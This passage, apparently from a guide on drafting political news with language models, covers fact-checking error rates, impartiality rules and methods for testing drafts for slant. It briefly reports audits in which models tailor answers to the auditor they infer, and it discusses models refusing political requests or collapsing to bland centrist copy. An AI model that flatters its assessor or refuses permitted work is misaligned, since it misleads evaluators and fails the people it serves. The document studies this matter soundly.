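For GPT-5.5 this gives 11 percent, and for Claude 53 percent. The shares that Wilde and colleagues observed were lower, at 8.9 and 41.1 percent, so the false claims were concentrated in fewer answers. A faulty GPT-5.5 answer had about 1.3 false claims on average, and a faulty Claude answer about 1.8. Part of the gap between the calculated and observed shares arises because some answers are longer than others. The rest is probably because one bad source can lead to several false claims, and because some subjects are harder than others. A checker who finds one false claim should therefore look carefully for others, starting with claims that rely on the same source.

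All four models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The best way for a newsroom to find out how many is to check a sample of drafts claim by claim and record every error. In 50 drafts, a model as good as GPT-5.5 should produce about six false claims. That sample is too small to measure such a low rate precisely, but large enough to distinguish it from a rate five times as high.

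### A hand check of published articles

Human-written articles contain errors too, so the fair comparison for a generated draft is with human copy. Russell and colleagues checked articles by hand and found errors in 41 of 100 labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human-written. A *Santa Fe Reporter* article said a federal programme would expire in 2030 instead of 2027. An *Advocate-Messenger* article about the newspaper's own history said it printed five days a week instead of two, an error anyone on the staff could have caught.

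The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a model. The researchers do not report matching the two groups by newspaper or subject. Newspapers that publish a lot of generated copy may also have fewer editors, and would then make more mistakes with or without a model. The researchers also do not report hiding the detector's labels from the people checking the articles, and people tend to look harder for made-up details in an article they believe a machine wrote. The hand check also left out articles labelled mixed, which may include generated drafts that a reporter half rewrote, so the generated articles it covered were skewed toward unedited drafts.

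Some of the errors may not have come from a model. The *LA Sentinel* article that referred to "former President Trump" also included the claim, in a quotation, that 52 percent of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The true figure is 19 percent. The speaker may have got it wrong, in which case the paper's fault was printing the figure without correcting it.

The 41 percent is best read as the error rate when newspapers publish generated copy with little editing, using models from 2025 or earlier. By the arithmetic above, a model as accurate as GPT-5.5 and a checker who catches 80 percent of its errors would let through 2.4 false claims per 100 articles, which is better than the 5 percent for human-written articles in this sample. The comparison is rough because the two tests are very different, and it fails for weaker models or weaker checking. Still, it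 shows that a thoroughly checked generated draft need not be less accurate than ordinary local news.

### Automatic checkers

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so newsrooms will want software to do some of it. The difficulty is that even experts often disagree about whether a claim is true. Wilde and colleagues measured their experts' agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

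α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The experts who checked claims reached an alpha of only 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If they rated about a fifth of the claims false, the share the test set was designed to have, two experts would have disagreed on roughly one claim in five. Other experts agreed much better on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

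Most of the disagreements were about how strictly to judge a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. One expert may accept this because many governments have said so, while another may want a count. An editor can avoid this argument by naming the governments instead.

Wilde and colleagues' averages imply that the automatic judge also rejected about a quarter of the test claims that experts had accepted, and passed nearly a quarter of those that experts had rejected. The test claims must have been unusually difficult, since the judge rejected fewer than 5 percent of any model's claims in the main run. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found the judge right or reasonable in 60 percent of them. For example, the judge had rejected a claim about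 "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme expiring, when some remained. Overall, the researchers consider about 85 percent of the judge's rejections correct or defensible, so the false-claim rates in the first NewsBench table are probably somewhat too high.

Comparing a draft with a fixed text is a much easier job for software. GPT-5.5's labels in the browser study matched a person's on 94 percent of 880 sentences, although a program that labelled every sentence "supported" would have matched on about 81 percent. Two people who labelled a subset of the sentences agreed on 87 percent. Another reason to draft from a packet is that the program can check the draft against the same packet without searching the web. It is probably sensible to check with a different company's model, which is less likely to share the drafting model's mistakes.

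The checker should start with the claims the program rejected, while she is fresh, and then check the rest. If she skips the claims the program passed, any errors it missed will appear in print.

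## What a political story has to get right

A draft can pass every accuracy check and still be unfair. Suppose a story about a city council's vote to limit rent increases quotes three tenants word for word and no landlord. Every claim matches the packet, but readers get only one side's account. Political copy therefore also requires *impartiality*, the duty to report contested matters without favouring a side and in proportion to the evidence.

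### Who has to be impartial

British broadcasters have a legal duty of impartiality, which Documentary Magazine traces to the Television Act of 1954. The regulator, Ofcom, sets out the rules in its Broadcasting Code. *Section five* (2021) of the Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or cover every argument, but they must keep the company's own political opinions off the air. On major controversies, they must also include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight.

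Those rules cover television and radio, though Channel 4's *Due impartiality* applies the same standards to the channel's online content. Written news from the BBC may soon come under similar rules. The BBC's agreement with the government, updated in December 2025, requires Ofcom to write a code for the corporation's online material, and Ofcom published a draft for consultation in July 2026. Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) would require due impartiality in articles on the BBC's website and apps and in its social media posts, and would allow Ofcom to impose sanctions for serious or repeated breaches. The BBC already uses a model to rewrite regional stories in its house style, and a badly worded instruction in such a tool could cause the same breach in many articles before anybody noticed.

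The BBC's guidelines, in the version in force since September 2025, put impartiality before accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. That order is odd, because nobody can weigh the two sides of a factual dispute without first finding out what is true. The guidelines also extend the duty of impartiality beyond politics and public policy to any subject of intense public debate, including one that matters only in a particular community.

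American newspapers have no such legal duty, and the courts would probably not allow one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them. American broadcasters once had to present contrasting views on controversial issues, but the Federal Communications Commission dropped that rule, the fairness doctrine, in 1987. American newspapers that report impartially do so by choice. News agencies such as AP and Reuters have a commercial reason to be impartial, since they sell the same story to customers across the political spectrum.

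### The standards in practice

Impartiality means giving each view the weight it deserves on the question at hand, not the same number of lines. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, so the weight should depend on the evidence. If a politician says they do, a story that simply sets one doctor against him creates *false balance* by presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A story about whether a state should make vaccination compulsory also involves values, so it should reflect the range of opinion that people actually hold. Most political stories mix fact and values, and a reporter preparing a packet can help by marking which items are findings and which are opinions about what to do.

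A story should attribute a contested claim to a named source, using a plain verb. "Said" is nearly always right. "Claimed" suggests that the speaker is wrong, "pointed out" that she is right, and "admitted" that she has something to hide. "Critics say" doesn't identify who made the claim. Attribution doesn't excuse repeating a falsehood without correcting it. If a senator gives a crime figure that is double the official one, the next sentence should give the official figure.

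Some political terms are used mainly by one side. AP told its reporters in 2013 to stop writing "illegal immigrant" and to use "illegal" only for actions. It also prefers "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights" to "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Reuters does not call a particular person or group "terrorist" unless it is quoting somebody. A model drafting from a press release is likely to reuse its terms. The simplest remedy is to include in the instruction a short list of terms to use and terms to avoid.

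People whom a story criticises should get a chance to respond, and the story should report their response fairly. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's aim that Claude pass the *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. An editor can apply the same test to a paraphrased reply. But a model that passes the test can write a very convincing account of what landlords would say about a rent limit, and a newspaper may be tempted to print it as their response. That account is a generated argument, and the newspaper still has to ask landlords for their views.

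A single true fact, given as context, can tilt a story. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told only that the present share is 30 percent. The answer may look like an endorsement of 30 percent. In a news story, adding a comparison, such as last year's share or the share in similar places, usually fixes this.

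A political story needs to separate opinion clearly from reporting. Ofcom bars news presenters and reporters from giving their own opinions in news programmes, and requires broadcasters to signal a "personal view" programme at the outset. In a written draft, opinion tends to appear in the last sentence, where a model often adds a line about what the events mean.

Near an election all of this becomes stricter, and coverage is no longer weighted by the evidence for each party's beliefs. According to its *Due impartiality and elections statement*, Ofcom proposed in November 2016 to drop the category of "larger parties" from the election rules and let broadcasters decide coverage by evidence of past and current support. The draft code for the BBC's online material has the same test, and also requires the BBC to consider coverage for other parties and independents with significant views. For the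 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the BBC aimed for a "broad balance" between the two sides, normally across each week of the campaign. Prosser (2016), in *BBC issues editorial guidelines for EU referendum*, explains that nobody could achieve this with a formula or a stopwatch.

A model that drafts one story from one packet doesn't know what the outlet has already run, so it cannot balance coverage over a week. An editor has to keep track of that. The draft BBC code also has timing rules that an automated system could easily break. Discussion of election issues must stop when polling stations open, and the BBC may not publish opinion poll results on polling day until voting ends. A newsroom that schedules automated drafts needs someone to switch them off in time.

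### A marked-up draft

The following packet describes an invented American city, Port Ellery. Only the San Francisco study is real.

- **N1**, notes: the council voted 5–4 on Monday to limit yearly rent increases to 3 percent in buildings more than 15 years old, from 1 January.
- **N2**, notes: Council member Maria Santos, who proposed the cap, said it would let families stay in their homes.
- **N3**, notes: Council member Paul Brandt, who voted against, said owners would sell instead of renting, which would leave fewer homes to let.
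- **N4**, phone interview: Ellen Marsh, director of the Port Ellery Property Owners' Association, said members' insurance bills rose 20 percent last year and the association may sue.
- **D1**, housing office memo: the cap covers 12,000 of the city's 31,000 rented homes.
- **D2**, election notice: Santos, Brandt and Joan Keller are running for mayor on 3 November, in three weeks.
- **R1**, study by the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019): after San Francisco extended rent control, tenants in the newly covered buildings were more likely to stay, and owners of those buildings cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 percent.

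A poor draft from this packet might read:

> The city council finally acted to protect struggling renters on Monday, passing a common-sense cap on rent increases. The 3 percent limit will keep families in their homes. Landlord lobbyists claimed the measure would hurt housing, while supporters pointed out that rents have soared. Experts remain divided on whether rent caps work. Opponents are now threatening a lawsuit that could leave thousands of tenants without protection.

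| Draft sentence | What is wrong | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| The city council finally acted to protect struggling renters on Monday, passing a common-sense cap on rent increases. | "Finally", "protect", "struggling" and "common-sense" are opinion. Without the 5–4 vote, the decision looks uncontroversial. | Gives the vote, the limit and the buildings it applies to. |
| The 3 percent limit will keep families in their homes. | This is Santos's prediction, stated as fact. It also hides that most rented homes are outside the cap. | Attributes the prediction to Santos and adds the housing office's figures. |
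| Landlord lobbyists claimed the measure would hurt housing, while supporters pointed out that rents have soared. | The verbs favour one side, and nobody has a name. Brandt's specific objection has shrunk to "hurt housing". No item supports "rents have soared". | Names Brandt and gives his reason. Cuts the claim about soaring rents. |
| Experts remain divided on whether rent caps work. | This is false balance. The study found two effects, and each side is talking about one of them. | Reports both findings and where they come from. |
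| Opponents are now threatening a lawsuit that could leave thousands of tenants without protection. | The association said that it may sue. The story gives a consequence for tenants and none of the owners' reasons. | Names Marsh and reports what she said, including the owners' costs. |

The most serious fault is in none of these rows. Two of the council members on opposite sides of the vote are running against each other for mayor, and the draft leaves that out. The editor also notices that the third candidate has had no chance to comment, so the reporter phones her. The corrected version reads:

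> Port Ellery's council voted 5–4 on Monday to limit yearly rent increases to 3 percent in buildings more than 15 years old. The cap starts on 1 January and covers 12,000 of the city's 31,000 rented homes, according to the housing office. Council member Maria Santos, who proposed it, said it would let families stay in their homes. Paul Brandt, who voted against it, said owners would sell instead of renting, leaving fewer homes to rent. A 2019 study of San Francisco found that rent control there made tenants in newly covered buildings more likely to stay and led the owners to cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 percent. Ellen Marsh, director of the Port Ellery Property Owners' Association, said members' insurance bills rose 20 percent last year and that the association may sue. Santos and Brandt are both running for mayor on 3 November. Joan Keller, the third candidate, said she would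 have voted for a 5 percent limit.

The fair version is more than twice as long, which is a drawback. If the newsroom has room for only 70 words, it should probably cut the mention of the insurance bills before either council member's argument.

### The dispute over neutrality

People could still dispute some choices in the corrected story. The reporter opened with the vote rather than the mayoral race. She relied on one study of one city, and a landlord might ask why the story mentions the insurance bills after that study.

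Critics of neutrality argue that claiming to be neutral hides choices like these. In a 2020 essay for the *New York Times*, the reporter Wesley Lowery wrote that white reporters and editors had largely decided what counted as objective truth in the American mainstream. His best example is "officer-involved shooting", a police term that sounds neutral but avoids saying that an officer shot somebody. Documentary Magazine questions the BBC's wish to avoid even the perception of bias, asking whether everyone's perception counts equally and whether the BBC can ever avoid seeming biased to somebody.

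Defenders of neutrality treat it as a discipline. Martin Baron, a former editor of the *Washington Post*, argued in a 2023 essay for that paper that journalists should be objective in the way we expect judges and doctors to be, by testing their assumptions against evidence and reporting what they find. He explicitly rejected false balance. Audiences seem to want this discipline too. Advanced Television's *UK broadcasters warned on due impartiality* describes research for Ofcom in which 157 people in 29 focus groups strongly valued due impartiality, above all in news. The research doesn't show that broadcasters deliver it.

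Lowery and Baron both want reporters to state plainly what the evidence shows, and both dislike stories that use two quotations to avoid doing so. They disagree about whether a newsroom's usual procedures correct its blind spots or protect them. Lowery clearly has a point, since many editors who believed in neutral language let "officer-involved shooting" through. But the phrase is vague and one-sided, which are faults by Baron's standard too.

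Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that perfect neutrality is impossible. They reason that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is itself a political position. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since inaction tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Nor could anyone verify that an outlet had achieved neutrality, because the consequences of a choice are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden.

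Language models add technical obstacles. Their training data has biases, and so do the people who rate their answers. The same request can produce a different draft each time, so a model could be neutral on average and still lean in the one draft an editor publishes.

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways of approximating it, each with drawbacks. A model can refuse a political request, which is clear and safe but useless to the person who asked, and refusing only one side's requests makes things worse. It can set out all the reasonable viewpoints, which is informative but long, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can give weak views equal credit. It can also give a biased answer and label it as biased.

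One of the eight is easy to adopt in a newsroom. Fisher and colleagues call it uniform neutrality and write it as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

where *M* is the model, *x* is the request, and *K* and *L* are two different sets of background information about the user. The model should give roughly the same output whoever is asking. If two reporters submit the same packet and one has spent months discussing her politics with the chatbot, their drafts should not differ for that reason. A newsroom can come closer to this by drafting through a shared tool that keeps no memory of individual users.

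The argument that neutrality is impossible is sound as far as it goes, but it weakens the standards less than it seems to. An editor can delete "common-sense" and name the landlord without a theory of neutrality, because she only has to recognise a fault, and people of different politics can often agree on what counts as one. Where they can't, as with the choice of opening, the argument is a good reason for a person to make the choice and be ready to defend it.

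### What model makers require of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, makes an objective point of view the default (OpenAI, 2025). On disputed topics, the models should give the strongest argument for each position and allot attention to each according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures conflict when many people believe something that the evidence contradicts. The Spec deals with the clearest cases by ruling out false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view.

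OpenAI has since issued newer versions, including one on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. In Taiwan, 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reported that objectivity remains the default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they want. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do not yet fully meet the new rules.

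Anthropic set similar defaults in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants the model to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". By default, Claude should use neutral terms rather than loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions, and offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The last default is limited to questions without a consensus, so Claude doesn't have to invent a second side to a settled question in a news story.

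Anthropic produces this behaviour in two ways. It trains Claude with rewards for answers closer to a list of traits, such as replying so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. It also uses a system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Anthropic's website. Fortune (2025) judged that the effort went well beyond typical marketing language. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* was more suspicious, citing a trait about respecting traditional values and institutions as a sign that Anthropic was aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. The full trait includes progressive viewpoints alongside traditional ones, so the wording is weaker evidence than The Decoder suggests. Still, a company's idea of the political middle can shift when the government changes, and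 Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Anthropic notes in a footnote that its standards for political discussion apply on its own platforms, and that customers who build tools through its programming interface may set their own values within its usage policy. A newspaper that connects Claude to its editing software therefore cannot rely on the website's political instructions and needs to write its own.

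Models often fall short of the rules that companies publish for them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation. People don't always agree with the rules either. In an OpenAI study of public attitudes, participants agreed about 80 percent of the time with rankings of answers based on the company's Model Spec, and political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered.

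Even a model that followed every rule would not be an impartial reporter. The companies wrote their rules mainly for conversations, to keep a model from swaying the person it is talking to. A reporter also has a duty to publish facts that hurt one side. If an audit shows that a mayor lied about a contract, a fair story will be bad for the mayor, and a model that tends to balance may soften it with a paragraph on the mayor's achievements. The editor should check for this kind of softening too.

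### The American order on neutral AI

The US government has its own definition of neutrality for the AI it buys. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

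The order does not regulate newspapers, or models that companies sell to buyers outside the government. It could affect newsrooms indirectly if a company sells the same model to a government agency and a newspaper, and trains it to satisfy the agency. The order illustrates the argument of Fisher and colleagues. It requires models to be nonpartisan, but its main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which one American party broadly supports and the other opposes.

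### Writing for a partisan outlet

All of these rules allow a viewpoint that somebody has openly requested. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed and others are defaults that users and developers can change. Objectivity is a default. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the correct response is to do so. Anthropic likewise expects Claude to generally accommodate businesses that want different political defaults, within limits. So a progressive magazine or a conservative website can usually get a model to write in its voice, though whether it should is a question of journalistic ethics.

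Advocacy can be honest. The Editors' Code of Practice, which many British newspapers follow, lets the press campaign as long as it distinguishes clearly between comment, conjecture and fact. A progressive magazine could write that Port Ellery's council "has at last given renters some security", and a conservative one that it "has made letting a home a worse bargain". Readers who know the publication will expect its point of view. Either magazine could draft its editorial with a model and still be fair to readers, provided that an editor chose the position and checked the facts.

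Neither magazine may invent facts. Asking for a partisan voice probably raises the risk of invention, because a model imitating one side's articles will tend to use the statistics and anecdotes found in those articles, whether or not they are in the packet. Selective use of a real source can mislead almost as badly. An editorial may argue that keeping tenants in their homes is worth some loss of rental housing, but it misuses the San Francisco study if it cites the first finding and leaves out the second.

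Disguised opinion is also off limits, even when the facts are accurate. American political groups have funded networks of websites that look like ordinary local newspapers. These sites deceive readers through their mastheads as much as through their articles. Editorials published under the names of local residents who don't exist are also deceptive, as are campaign talking points formatted as news reports.

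OpenAI adds a limit that no publisher can switch off. Its models may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but not material designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. The October 2025 Spec gives the example of a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. A newspaper may have ChatGPT draft one editorial against the rent cap for all its readers, but not one version that plays on the fears of elderly subscribers and another aimed at young ones. The rule is sensible for editors using any model, because readers who receive different arguments cannot check them with one another.

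A varied partisan press may also serve a kind of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues describe eight approximations of neutrality, the last of which is neutrality through diversity. Under this approach, systems lean different ways, their answers to a given request vary by more than some threshold, and people can choose among them. Newspapers have long offered this kind of choice in countries with a strong partisan press. But if the progressive and the conservative magazine both draft with the same model, some of that diversity disappears, because the facts they choose, the order they put them in and their phrasing grow more alike, even if their conclusions differ.

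## Testing generated political copy for slant

*Slant* is a tilt toward one political side through wording, emphasis, choice of sources or omission. A partisan magazine wants it, but a newspaper that promises impartial reports has to check whether its drafts are slanted when nobody asked for that. An editor can remove slant from a single draft by hand, as with the rent-cap story, but some slant only shows up over many drafts. If a model calls Republican proposals "controversial" in three stories out of ten and Democratic ones in one out of ten, an editor reading any one story would see nothing wrong.

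Researchers measure slant in four main ways, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Has people or a model place each text on a scale from left to right | Falsehoods and omissions in a text that sounds moderate |
| Paired requests | Exchanges the parties or positions and compares the results | Faults that affect both sides equally |
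| Comparison with the source | Labels the source and the draft, and looks for a change | Slant that was already in the source |
| Reader ratings | Asks people of both parties which way a text leans | The difference between slant and an unwelcome fact |

### Labels from people and models

In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and had to explain each score. A neutral public health announcement would score 50. The explanation is more useful to an editor than the number, because she can look up the phrase behind the score and decide whether she agrees. Even trained experts may disagree about scores like these.

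It helps to tell the judging model what to look for. In their study of browser summaries, Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a five-point scale from far left to far right, with a definition of each side. The model had to judge the author's framing (what a text puts first, what it calls things and what causes it suggests) and ignore the politics of people the author quoted. Without that rule, a fair report of a fiery speech would count as slanted, but the rule also makes it harder to catch a story that takes sides through its choice of quotations. Two people who labelled the same 100 texts agreed on 79 percent of them, and the model agreed with one of those people on 80 percent, so it was about as reliable as a second person.

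A model asked to judge slant without definitions relies on whatever it learned in training. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on some 22,000 BBC and *Guardian* articles that mentioned the war in Ukraine or the conflict between Israel and Hamas. The prompts for Gemini and DeepSeek asked for "Left", "Right" or "Centre" without explaining the words. DeepSeek consistently placed the coverage on the left, while Gemini and BERT, an older classifier, put it closer to the centre. An editor who used only one of these models could mistake its verdict for a fact about the newspaper.

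Another common test gives a model a political questionnaire instead of a news task. The results usually place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that these scores partly reflect models adapting to the kind of person they infer is asking. More importantly, a newsroom doesn't publish the model's opinions on tax, so it should ignore questionnaires and test drafts.

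### A paired test on one story

Suppose a newsroom wants to know whether a model treats the two American parties alike in stories about misconduct. The packet below is invented.

- **D1**, state auditor's report, page 3: Governor Helen Strand's office gave a $2.1 million road contract to one firm without seeking other bids. State law requires three bids for contracts above $500,000.
- **N1**, notes: Strand said a storm had washed out the road, and that waiting for bids would have cut off two towns for weeks.
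- **N2**, notes: Senate leader Mark Dolan called for a hearing.
- **N3**, notes: Strand is a Democrat and Dolan is a Republican.

The test then takes five steps.

1. Write a second packet in which Strand is the Republican and Dolan is the Democrat. Change nothing else.
2. Get 20 drafts from each packet, using the same instruction and a new conversation every time. The model picks its words partly at random, so one pair of drafts shows very little.
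3. In all 40 drafts, replace the name of Strand's party with "Party A" and Dolan's with "Party B", then shuffle them. Nobody can now tell which packet a draft came from.
4. Have two colleagues with different politics count features that they agreed on beforehand.
5. Restore the party names and compare the counts.

The counts might look like this.

| Feature of the draft | Strand a Democrat (20 drafts) | Strand a Republican (20 drafts) |
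|---|---|---|
| Mentions the storm in the opening sentence | 4 | 3 |
| Says that Strand's office "broke the law" | 2 | 7 |
| Puts Strand's explanation before Dolan's demand | 6 | 7 |
| Adds a claim that is not in the packet | 3 | 3 |

The gap in the second row is large but could be due to chance. On identical facts, a Republican governor "broke the law" in 35 percent of drafts and a Democratic one in 10 percent. If party made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about one test in eight, and counting four features makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap by chance. The newsroom should run more drafts before concluding that the model is slanted. If the same rates held over 60 drafts from each packet (6 against 21), chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one test in a hundred.

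If the gap is real, the simplest remedy is to leave N3 out of the packet and have the reporter add the parties afterwards. That works for an invented governor, but the model probably already knows a real governor's party, so the packet would also have to use "the governor" and "the Senate leader" instead of names.

The third row shows a weakness in the test. Most drafts put Dolan's demand ahead of Strand's explanation whichever party she belongs to, which counts as equal treatment even though a governor of either party could fairly complain about it. The test also doesn't work for every story. If a packet had Republicans proposing to expand abortion rights and Democrats resisting, the drafts would mostly reflect how odd that is.

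### The model makers' own tests

For issues like abortion, a tester can swap the positions instead of the parties. Anthropic did this in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low mark for even-handedness.

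Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. Anthropic was testing its own models, so it is mildly reassuring that they did not come first. However, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

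Anthropic also checked the grader and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, while people doing a similar job agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. That agreement doesn't show that the models were right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the request called for. A newsroom that uses a model as its judge should expect the same leniency toward bland drafts that don't do what was asked.

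The measure has a deeper problem for news because it rewards equally strong evidence on both sides, even on questions where the evidence is not equally strong. A model with a perfect score on those questions would be producing false balance.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies the wording of questions. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. A model then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Of these, only one-sided coverage is a classic fault of news copy, though a draft that amplifies its source's anger has a fault similar to amplifying the user's view.

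OpenAI's GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. They stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. These results are a good reason to keep heated language out of a drafting instruction and to be wary of a packet made up of one campaign's press releases.

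OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most people are asking about recipes, code and homework, though. Suppose one answer in a thousand were about politics. Then 0.01 percent of all answers would be 10 percent of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't give the share that was political, so the estimate is little help in predicting how much bias a political reporter would see. The test also left out web search, so it didn't measure slant in the choice of sources.

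### Asking models to lean

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center*, tested how far nine models would slant summaries of political news to the left or right. They used 1,000 articles, a third each labelled left, centre and right. Each model summarised every article in about 100 tokens under four instructions: be faithful to the article, be centrist, lean left, or lean right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary. The table gives the share of summaries whose label matched the instruction or, in the last column, the label of the original article.

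| Model | Asked for left | Asked for centre | Asked for right | Asked to be faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% | 40.9% |

Every model in the table produced a left-leaning summary more reliably than a right-leaning one. The smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, all did poorly when asked to lean right. Ministral 3 did about as well as the commercial models when asked to lean left, but Qwen 3 succeeded only 12 percent of the time on the left and 7 percent on the right. When a summary missed its target, it usually landed in the centre and rarely on the opposite side, a pattern that Kennedy and colleagues call centre-collapse.

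These results may partly reflect the judge as well as the models that wrote the summaries. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, and it was also one of the nine models tested. When Kennedy and colleagues had it label 12,000 full articles, it matched the reference labels only about 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Like the other commercial models, it chose "centre" too often. If it is less likely to recognise a right-leaning text than a left-leaning one, the gap between 88.8 and 60.5 percent could appear even if GPT-5 wrote both kinds equally well. A few hundred summaries labelled by conservative and progressive readers would settle this, but the study has none.

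The last column is even harder to interpret. A judge that called everything "centre" would score 33 percent, because a third of the articles were centrist. A judge that got 47 percent of the original articles right could hardly score much above 47 percent on perfect summaries of them. The models' scores of 41 to 44 percent fall between these two figures, so they can't show whether faithful summaries lose an article's slant. The reference labels also use the categories of AllSides, an organisation best known for rating whole outlets, and probably reflect where an article appeared more than how it was written. A plain report of a budget vote in a conservative newspaper may count as "right".

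Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models prefer cautious, centrist language, and that Grok 4 is more expressive because xAI tries harder to avoid needless refusals. This is plausible, but they did not compare versions of one model with more and less safety training, so it remains a guess. Whatever the cause, a conservative magazine that asks a model to write in its house voice will probably get a moderate draft more often than a progressive magazine will, and should expect to rewrite more.

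### Toning down

Xia and colleagues measured what happens to slant when nobody mentions it, which is closer to what an ordinary newsroom wants to know. The three browsers' summaries were more neutral than the original for 28.3 percent of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of the 2,477 right-leaning ones. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7 percent got neutral summaries. Some of the apparent toning down may come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks an article as slanted and then correctly marks the summary as neutral, the summary looks like an improvement.

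The picture is less even when the question is whether an article favours or criticises a party.

| Article's stance | Articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |

The generated copy kept less of the praise for Republicans than for Democrats, and more of the criticism. Taken alone, this result would support the suspicion that these products favour Democrats.

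Xia and colleagues went back to 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries and found two other possible explanations. First, praise tends to consist of upbeat wording, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily drops, while criticism is more often the substance of an article, so it stays in the summary. Second, articles critical of Republicans tended to be about nothing else, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. In the full collection, 27 percent of the articles critical of Democrats also favoured Republicans, but only 14 percent of those critical of Republicans also favoured Democrats.

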